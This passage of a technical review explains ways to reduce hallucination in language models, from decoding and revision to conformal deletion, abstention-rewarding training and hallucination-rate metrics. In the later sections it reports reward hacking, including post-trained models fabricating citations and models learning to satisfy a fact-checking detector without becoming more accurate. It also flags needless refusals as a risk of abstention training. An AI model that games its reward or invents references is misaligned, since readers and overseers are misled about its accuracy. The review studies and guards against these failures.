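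In its second run, context-aware decoding removes only the source and keeps the instruction. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) applies the method to summaries that answer a particular question, removing the document and keeping the question.

Shi and colleagues tested older models on news summaries and on questions with a supporting passage. In one question set, NQ-Swap, the correct answer in each passage had been replaced with a random name or other entity. A model's score on NQ-Swap is the share of its answers that match the replacement.

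| Test | LLaMA 30B | With the method | FLAN-T5 11B | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, automatic factuality score | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| Questions with the original passage, % correct | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| Questions with an altered passage, % matching it | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

In the last row, LLaMA became almost four times as likely to repeat a planted falsehood. That is a success if the goal is to follow the passage, but a failure if a search has returned a wrong page. If "18" and "28" were exchanged in the worked example, the model would remember the right figure, the passage would contain the wrong one, and the method would turn a correct answer into an error. The errors that Leung and colleagues traced to faulty searches suggest that wrong passages are common enough to matter.

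A merely irrelevant passage does less harm. If it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the ratio in the formula is 1 and the adjustment has no effect. The method also doesn't distinguish the relevant parts of a source from the rest. The trial account could make both "412" and "18" more likely, and the formula would raise both.

FLAN-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions, gained much less than LLaMA and lost three points on the ordinary questions. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5 having been trained on the dataset those questions came from. Current chat models have had far more instruction training, so they may have less to gain. The method also roughly doubles the computation for each token, apart from what the program can reuse, and requires the model's full token probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots rarely get.

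Later methods draw the contrast from inside the model. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes DoLa, which compares the predictions of earlier and later layers on the assumption that later ones are more factual. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares the model with a copy whose retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from the input, are switched off. The copy should hallucinate more, so the program favours tokens that the intact model rates as more likely than the copy does. Neither method needs a separate source text that can be removed for comparison, but both need access to the model's internal values.

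### Checking and revising the draft

Revision tries to correct the errors in a draft. RARR, which Gao, Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022, revises drafts using evidence from the web. A language model writes questions about the draft, such as "By how much did weekly dosing cut relapses?", and a search fetches passages that may answer them. The model then compares each passage with the draft and, where they disagree, edits the draft to match the passage, changing as little else as possible. The reader receives the passages along with the revised text. Gao and colleagues scored the result both on how well evidence supported it and on how much of the original it preserved, since a program could get a perfect support score by deleting almost everything.

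Given the trial account as evidence, this procedure should change 28 to 18 and "No participant withdrew" to "Two participants withdrew". It would probably leave the claim about the prize unchanged, because nothing in the account contradicts it. A system for medical summaries therefore needs a further rule to delete or mark claims that have no supporting evidence.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues introduced Chain-of-Verification in 2023 for models working from memory. The model writes a draft, plans questions that would test its claims, answers them, and uses the answers to write a final version. In the more careful variants, the model answers each question without seeing the draft, so it is less likely to repeat what it wrote. Experiments by Zhang, Press and colleagues support this design, since models recognised many of their own false claims when asked about them separately. But if the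 model has learned the wrong figure and gives 28 per cent every time, its answer to the test question will only confirm the draft.

A model can also introduce errors when it revises correct text. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Accuracy tended to fall because the models replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

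The hospital's detector raises 135 flags on 1,000 claims that contain 50 errors. Of those flags, 40 are right and 95 are false. Suppose an automatic reviser corrects 80 per cent of the 40 flagged errors, or 32. If it also spoils 10 per cent of the correct claims that were flagged, it adds about 10 errors, and the total falls from 50 to 28. If it spoils half of them, it adds about 48, and the total rises to 66. The reviser adds more errors than it removes once it spoils more than about a third of the falsely flagged claims, so it must be able to reject a flag and have enough evidence to do so.

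### Whether an explanation improves the correction

The reviser could receive any of these notes about the trial summary:

- The summary contains an error.
- The phrase "28 per cent" is wrong.
- The phrase "28 per cent" is wrong because the source gives 18 per cent.

With the first note, the model must find the error itself and may change the wrong claim. The second note gives the error's location, and the third also gives the answer, so the model only has to copy it. An improvement from the third note would therefore show the value of the evidence as much as that of an explanation.

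Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing where an error is helps models correct their reasoning, and their title gives the result: *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares explaining an error with only flagging it. The researchers gave models repeated chances to correct wrong answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Models corrected more answers when they received explanations from a stronger model with access to the right answer than when they were told only that they were wrong. Even so, accuracy levelled off below what the models could have reached by using the feedback fully.

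This favours giving the reviser a specific explanation, with two cautions. The feedback in that experiment concerned answers that were wrong, while most of the hospital's flags are false. A persuasive reason for a false flag might lead a model to change the correct figure of 412 adults, just as it might mislead a doctor. It is also easier to recognise a corrected answer to a problem than a good revision of a page, because the model can fix one figure on the page and alter another unnoticed.

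There is no correct value to copy for the prize. A reviser told only that the claim is "too vague" might invent a name and year, so the note should make clear that the source contains nothing about the prize and that the claim should be removed.

To limit the damage, a program can compare the two versions and reject changes outside the flagged words, then run the checker on the revised claims. The hospital could also test the three notes on the same summaries, including some with false flags, and count the errors corrected and the correct claims spoiled.

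### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

Some claims will remain doubtful after revision. Deleting those below a confidence threshold is simple, but if the threshold is arbitrary, the doctor can't tell how far to trust what is left. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold so that a set share of answers, such as 80 per cent, should contain no unsupported claims. The method belongs to conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses past errors to set limits on future ones.

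The program first splits each answer into claims and gives every claim a confidence score, for instance according to how often it recurs in repeated answers. People then label the claims in $n$ calibration answers. For each of these answers, the program records the highest score of any unsupported claim, or 0 if there is none. A cut-off at that score would have removed all the errors. To allow errors in at most a share $\alpha$ of new answers, the program sorts the $n$ recorded scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

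$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as its cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up. It keeps only claims with higher scores. If the new answer comes from the same source as the calibration answers, its own worst score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the cut-off is then at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

Suppose nine calibration answers have recorded scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The claims in the trial summary have confidence scores of 0.9 for the 412 adults, 0.5 for Denmark, 0.1 for the 28 per cent, 0.6 for no withdrawals and 0.2 for the prize.

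| Answers promised free of errors | Cut-off | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | 0.4 | 412 adults, Denmark, no withdrawals |
| At least 80% | 0.7 | 412 adults |
| At least 90% | 0.9 | None |

The 60 per cent setting keeps a false claim, which the guarantee allows in up to 40 per cent of answers. The 80 per cent setting removes every error but also removes the correct country. At 90 per cent, the summary is empty, which counts as a success because it contains no false claims. A 95 per cent guarantee would need at least 19 calibration answers, and a real system should use many more.

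How much of the text is kept depends mainly on the confidence score. If false claims often score as highly as true ones, the cut-off has to be high and much of the correct text is removed. Long answers are also harder, because a single false claim with a high score makes the whole answer incorrect. In tests that included biographies, short factual questions and mathematics, Mohri and Hashimoto report that they could guarantee 80 to 90 per cent correctness while keeping most of the original output, though the part removed could still include the one fact a doctor needs.

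The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- New questions and answers must resemble the calibration set. A new language model or a new medical subject can break this, and so can a conversation in which one error leads to another.
- The labels must be right. If an automatic checker supplied them, the guarantee covers only what that checker would accept.
- The promise is an average over all questions. A system could meet a 90 per cent target with 97 per cent on common diseases and 62 per cent on rare ones, if rare diseases made up a fifth of the questions.

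Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, address the last of these by letting the threshold depend on features of the question. Their method can also give a weaker guarantee for a difficult question to keep more of the answer, and report the level that applies to the user. This seems more useful to a doctor than a fixed guarantee that is met by removing the whole answer.

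Deletion can also break the connection between claims. If the program removes the step that calculates the number of relapses, the conclusion that depends on it may make no sense. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) record which claims depend on which others, and keep a claim only with the steps that support it. In a summary, the danger is more often that deletion changes the emphasis. Removing a correct but low-scoring report that two participants withdrew would make the treatment look safer. If a visible note said that the system had left out a statement on withdrawals, the doctor would at least know to look.

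### Choosing for each task

For question answering, the system should search before answering, especially for obscure facts, and read the pages it cites. Context-aware decoding is risky because the search may return a wrong page. Comparing passages from independent sources and showing the doctor any conflict is safer. If the evidence remains weak, the system should [decline to answer](#) rather than delete claims until only a fragment is left.

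In summarisation the model already has the document, so a web search adds little unless the reader wants background. Someone who runs their own model can try context-aware decoding, since the task is to follow the document. For most users, revision is more practical. The checker can compare "18 per cent" with "28 per cent", and the reviser can correct the figure and delete the prize. Deletion under a guarantee suits a list of independent findings better than a short summary, where removing any sentence can change the meaning.

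In dialogue, the system has to check each reply before adding it to the conversation history. If a wrong figure has already reached the user, correcting it silently leaves two conflicting figures in the conversation. The next reply should state the correction explicitly, for example by saying that the 28 per cent given earlier was wrong and that the trial found 18 per cent.

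## Training models to hallucinate less

Correcting a wrong figure in a finished summary doesn't make the model less likely to repeat the mistake. Further training can change the model's weights so that it gives the right figure in the first place or declines to answer. The best-known explanation of why models hallucinate is that pre-training makes some errors likely and the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

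### Why pre-training leaves errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin by arguing that a base model, which has had only pre-training, would produce errors even if its training text contained none. Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

A classifier for the second task receives an even mix of true statements from the training text and random plausible errors. The language model can do this job itself by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible errors and $V$ the set of valid statements. The share of the model's output that is wrong is then tied to the share of statements it misjudges:

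$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judging}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The second term is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how much of the model's output and how much of the training text lies above the probability cut-off. Pre-training tends to make it small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict text better just by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

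The result matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version for such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because the share seen once estimates how much the model has not seen at all.

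A newer version of the argument, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives the full bound. With $s$ as the share seen once, $N$ training examples and $W$ wrong answers to each question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For birthdays with $s = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0$, this guarantees an error rate of at least 18 per cent with 100 million examples but only 8 per cent with one million. The simple rule, which gives 20 per cent, therefore applies only to very large datasets.

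The size of an effect in an obscure medical trial is a fact of this kind, since perhaps only one paper reports it. Capital cities appear so often in training data that the bound is uninformative about them, and models rarely get them wrong. Some errors have other causes. Over ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, probably because models receive text as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". A related reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

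All of this concerns base models. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors but would predict text very poorly. Post-training, the later stages of training, could in principle teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

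The remedy is to make errors cost something and to state the cost in the question. A test sets a threshold $t$ and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, while a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. If the probability that the answer is right is $q$, the expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

Answering has a positive expected score only when the confidence $q$ exceeds the threshold $t$. Suppose the chatbot has a 60 per cent chance of being right about the relapse figure. At a threshold of 0.75, an error loses 3 points, so the expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$.

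| Threshold | Points lost for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, as does the version in *Nature*.)

The *Nature* paper uses another form of the same rule, giving $t$ points for declining and nothing for an error. At a threshold of 0.75, the chatbot would then choose between a certain 0.75 points and an expected 0.6. Stating the threshold matters because different uses call for different amounts of caution. If the threshold is not stated, no single model can be best for all of these uses, but a model that adjusts to a stated threshold could be.

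An experiment in the *Nature* paper shows how accuracy scores discourage caution. Four models answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The researchers then added a simple check in which each model answered twice and declined if its two answers were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are computed from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they may be off by about a point.

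| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

A ranking by accuracy would put Grok 4 without the check above GPT-5 with it, although Grok 4 gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the questions stated a one-point penalty and the scoring applied it, the check improved every model's score, raising GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

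### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that incentives can't remove hallucination because it results from how language models work. They say a model must always produce some continuation, and its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge of the world. It may learn to write "I don't know", but only as another pattern, and it has no basis for deciding when that answer is appropriate. As evidence, they present a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a formal database and forces the model to decline when a claim fails the check.

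The strong form of this argument conflicts with evidence from probes that models' activations contain information about correctness, and with the finding that features for known and unknown names change whether a model declines to answer. The oracle's success shows that an external check works where a suitable database exists, but not that better training can't reduce errors. The argument is much more plausible for repeated, confident errors, where the model may have no usable sign that anything is wrong.

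Whether hallucination is inevitable depends partly on what counts as success. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. The two claims are compatible, since a model that declines every question makes no false statements but also gives no right answers. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think that such a model would not be very useful.

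In practice, models may not follow a stated threshold. The four models in the *Nature* study declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found leading models "effectively penalty-blind" when prompts stated a penalty.

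In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent at a confidence threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which a model with fixed confidence in its answer would not do.

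Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.037. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing the risk of error. However, these models had not been trained under threshold scoring, so the result doesn't refute the claim that such training would change them.

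Users also rarely state a threshold, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges, and an answer can be more nuanced than right, wrong or "I don't know". A doctor might prefer "probably about a fifth, but check the paper" to a refusal. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, told IBM Think that penalising "I don't know" less during pre-training might have undesirable effects, because researchers don't fully understand why the present objective works so well.

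It is also hard to establish that rewards cause the errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tested whether post-training teaches models to invent references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to track. The study put 900 questions, a third of which had no correct citation, to open models at several stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it. Asking for citations also raised fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points in the original 12 models and 41.5 when the researchers added three more.

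But the increase was not concentrated on the questions most likely to make a model fabricate, where the researchers had predicted it would be. Instruction-following could explain the rest, since a model trained to follow instructions will supply references when asked. The study concludes "possibly, but not proven", and notes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

### Training on fact-checked answers

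The earlier approach rewarded true claims directly. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and scored them automatically, using either a checker like FActScore or the model's own confidence. They then used preference training, which trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This needs no human labels once the scoring program exists.

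One score for a whole answer gives the model little information about which claim was wrong. FENCE, introduced by Xie, Zhou and colleagues in 2024, trains a checker to write a verdict and a short critique for each claim. The system uses the critiques to revise sampled answers, scores the revised versions, and trains the model to prefer the best ones. For the trial summary, the critique would cite the source's figure of 18 per cent, and the revised summary would become the preferred example. The revision step avoids adding little-known facts, because training a model to state facts it never learned could teach it to invent similar ones.

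*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to long answers. Its reward combines the share of claims that are supported, the amount of detail, and the relevance of the answer. The trial summary shows why the reward needs to include detail and relevance.

| Candidate summary | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with three errors | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
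| "The trial took place in Denmark." | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| "The trial enrolled 412 adults in Denmark. Weekly dosing cut relapses by 18 per cent." | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The weekly dosing counts as a separate claim in the last row. A reward based only on the share of claims that are supported would score the last two summaries equally. The one-line version is much easier to write without errors, so training would tend to favour it. Counting supported claims separates the two, but could encourage the model to add true but irrelevant facts, so relevance matters too.

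### Rewarding the decision to decline

For short questions, the reward can follow the scoring rule itself. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A two-way reward gives −1 for both refusals and hallucinations, so a refusal and a hallucination on the same question have the same advantage and training can't favour either. The three-way reward gives the refusal a higher advantage than the hallucination, but a lower one than a correct answer to the same question, so training also discourages refusals on questions the model can answer.

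A fixed penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. TruthRL's penalty of 1 sets this threshold at 50 per cent, which may suit trivia but is surely too low for drug doses. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained separate models with different penalties, and these did better than a single model that received the penalty as an input.

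*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why earlier efforts to train one model for all thresholds failed. Those efforts used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Suppose that in four attempts at a question the model declines three times and is wrong once. The wrong answer's reward is −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9.

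| Threshold | Reward for the wrong answer | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.73 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −1.73 | −6.75 |

The division cancels the difference between the two penalties whenever a group contains exactly two different rewards. Groups with all three outcomes were rare in training, so He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties could then dominate training, so the team gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which leaves the best decision unchanged. By the end of training, a correct answer at a threshold of 0.9 earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9.

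Their method, RLEC, made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model respond to the threshold. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19 to 49 per cent, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. Results for TruthRL and the earlier threshold method hardly changed. The RLEC model was still overconfident, because its 81 per cent accuracy was below the 90 per cent the user had asked for. A rough estimate from multiplying the averages is that wrong answers fell from about 26 to 10 per cent of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from about 55 to 41 per cent.

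This behaviour may not generalise well. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on examples with stated thresholds and found that it didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen in training. It also stopped declining to answer when the prompt contained one extra line. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its own chance of being right.

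A developer could instead train the model to state its confidence and let a separate program apply the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for this by averaging the threshold score over all thresholds. If $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = v - (p - v)^2$$

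If the chatbot is right 60 per cent of the time, it earns an average of 0.36 by stating a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.24 by stating 0.95. It gains both by being accurate and by reporting its confidence correctly. A separate threshold still depends on good calibration data. When Moon adjusted confidence scores on one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to another, the result was worse than offering "I abstain" as a reply.

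*CalibraRL* (2026) combines both kinds of reward for answers based on retrieved documents. Before this training, many of the model's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, so one reward penalises the gap between confidence and correctness. The reward for declining to answer depends on how often the model's other attempts at the same question are right. A refusal should therefore earn less when the model could usually have answered correctly, which addresses the main danger of training models to abstain, needless refusals.

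### Using activations as a reward

Looking up every claim during training is slow, and an answer may contain dozens. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes instead. When the model writes a name or other detail that appears hallucinated, training teaches it either to correct the detail or to retract it and tell the user it is uncertain. One probe scores corrections and another scores retractions. The reward multiplies the probe's score by ratings for whether the text is legible and on topic, so an irrelevant reply gets almost no reward even if the probe scores it highly.

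*Features as Rewards* reports 58 per cent fewer hallucinations when the system also drew 32 samples and kept the best. Some of that reduction may come from the selection, which takes considerably more compute per answer. Retraction should be easier to learn than correction, since the model only needs to recognise the doubtful detail, not supply the right one. The difference would matter to a doctor who needs the relapse figure, but a count of hallucinations doesn't show which one the model learned.

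Training on any automatic reward risks producing text that satisfies the detector without being more accurate. In the citation study, for example, researchers trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It preferred the output of post-trained models 86 per cent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A model trained on this reward would learn to cite more, whether or not the references were real.

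A developer needs measurements outside the reward to detect these problems.

| What the model may learn | Score that improves anyway | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| To write shorter or vaguer answers | Share of claims supported | The number of correct claims, and how many questions it fully answers |
| To decline too often | Number of wrong answers | Refusals on questions that the model answered correctly before training |
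| To write text the detector approves | The detector's score | A second detector of a different kind, with human labels for a sample |

Suppose an answer contained 20 claims before training, 14 of them correct, and 8 afterwards, 7 of them correct. The share of correct claims has risen from 70 to 88 per cent, but the reader gets half as many correct claims. If the detector used in training flags 30 per cent of claims before training and 10 per cent after, while the rate for a second detector falls only from 30 to 27 per cent, most of the apparent gain is probably specific to the first detector. The second detector should have different weaknesses from the first. Two probes trained on the same labels could make the same mistakes, so a checker that searches for evidence is a better test of a reward based on activations.

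### What AA-Omniscience measures

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. It divides the wrong answers by all responses that are not fully correct, which include partial answers and refusals:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

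The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 per cent, then the highest on the test, and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. The hallucination rate covers only the 43 per cent of questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly. The model gave wrong answers to 86 per cent of those, or about 37 per cent of all questions, and declined or partly answered the remaining 6 per cent.

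The same model couldn't answer 43 of every 100 questions. If it had declined 39 of those, its rate would have fallen to 9 per cent with no change in its knowledge. Abstaining can lower the rate even when it loses correct answers. By the same formula, the consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate from about 97 to 23 per cent, although its accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent. The rate would be 0 for a model that declined every question and 100 per cent for one that answered 99 questions correctly and one incorrectly.

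A low hallucination rate is still valuable, because a refusal does less harm than an invented figure, but it should be read alongside accuracy. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, then an unreleased Google model, had the lowest rate on version 1.1 of the test as of 7 November 2026, among models that answered at least 45 per cent of questions correctly. Voss describes it as hallucinating 4.2 per cent of the time, but if version 1.1 uses the same formula, it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3 per cent of all questions. It could have declined more than half of them, so the rate alone doesn't show how many it could answer correctly.

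Hallucination rates from different tests can't be combined into one ranking. Voss also quotes a leaderboard from the company Vectara, updated in July 2026, on which GPT-5.4 had a rate of 7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.3 per cent. Vectara's test checks summaries against a supplied document, so a model can do well on it without knowing many facts. HalluHard's rates are much higher because its questions are deliberately difficult.

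Developers' own figures need the same care. OpenAI compared its older o4-mini model with a small version of GPT-5 on SimpleQA. According to IBM Think, o4-mini was slightly more accurate but wrong 75 per cent of the time, while the GPT-5 model declined more often and made fewer mistakes. Publishing only accuracy would make o4-mini look better, and publishing only the error rate would hide how often the GPT-5 model declined. A hospital choosing between models should ask for the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, and whether the model could search the web during the test.
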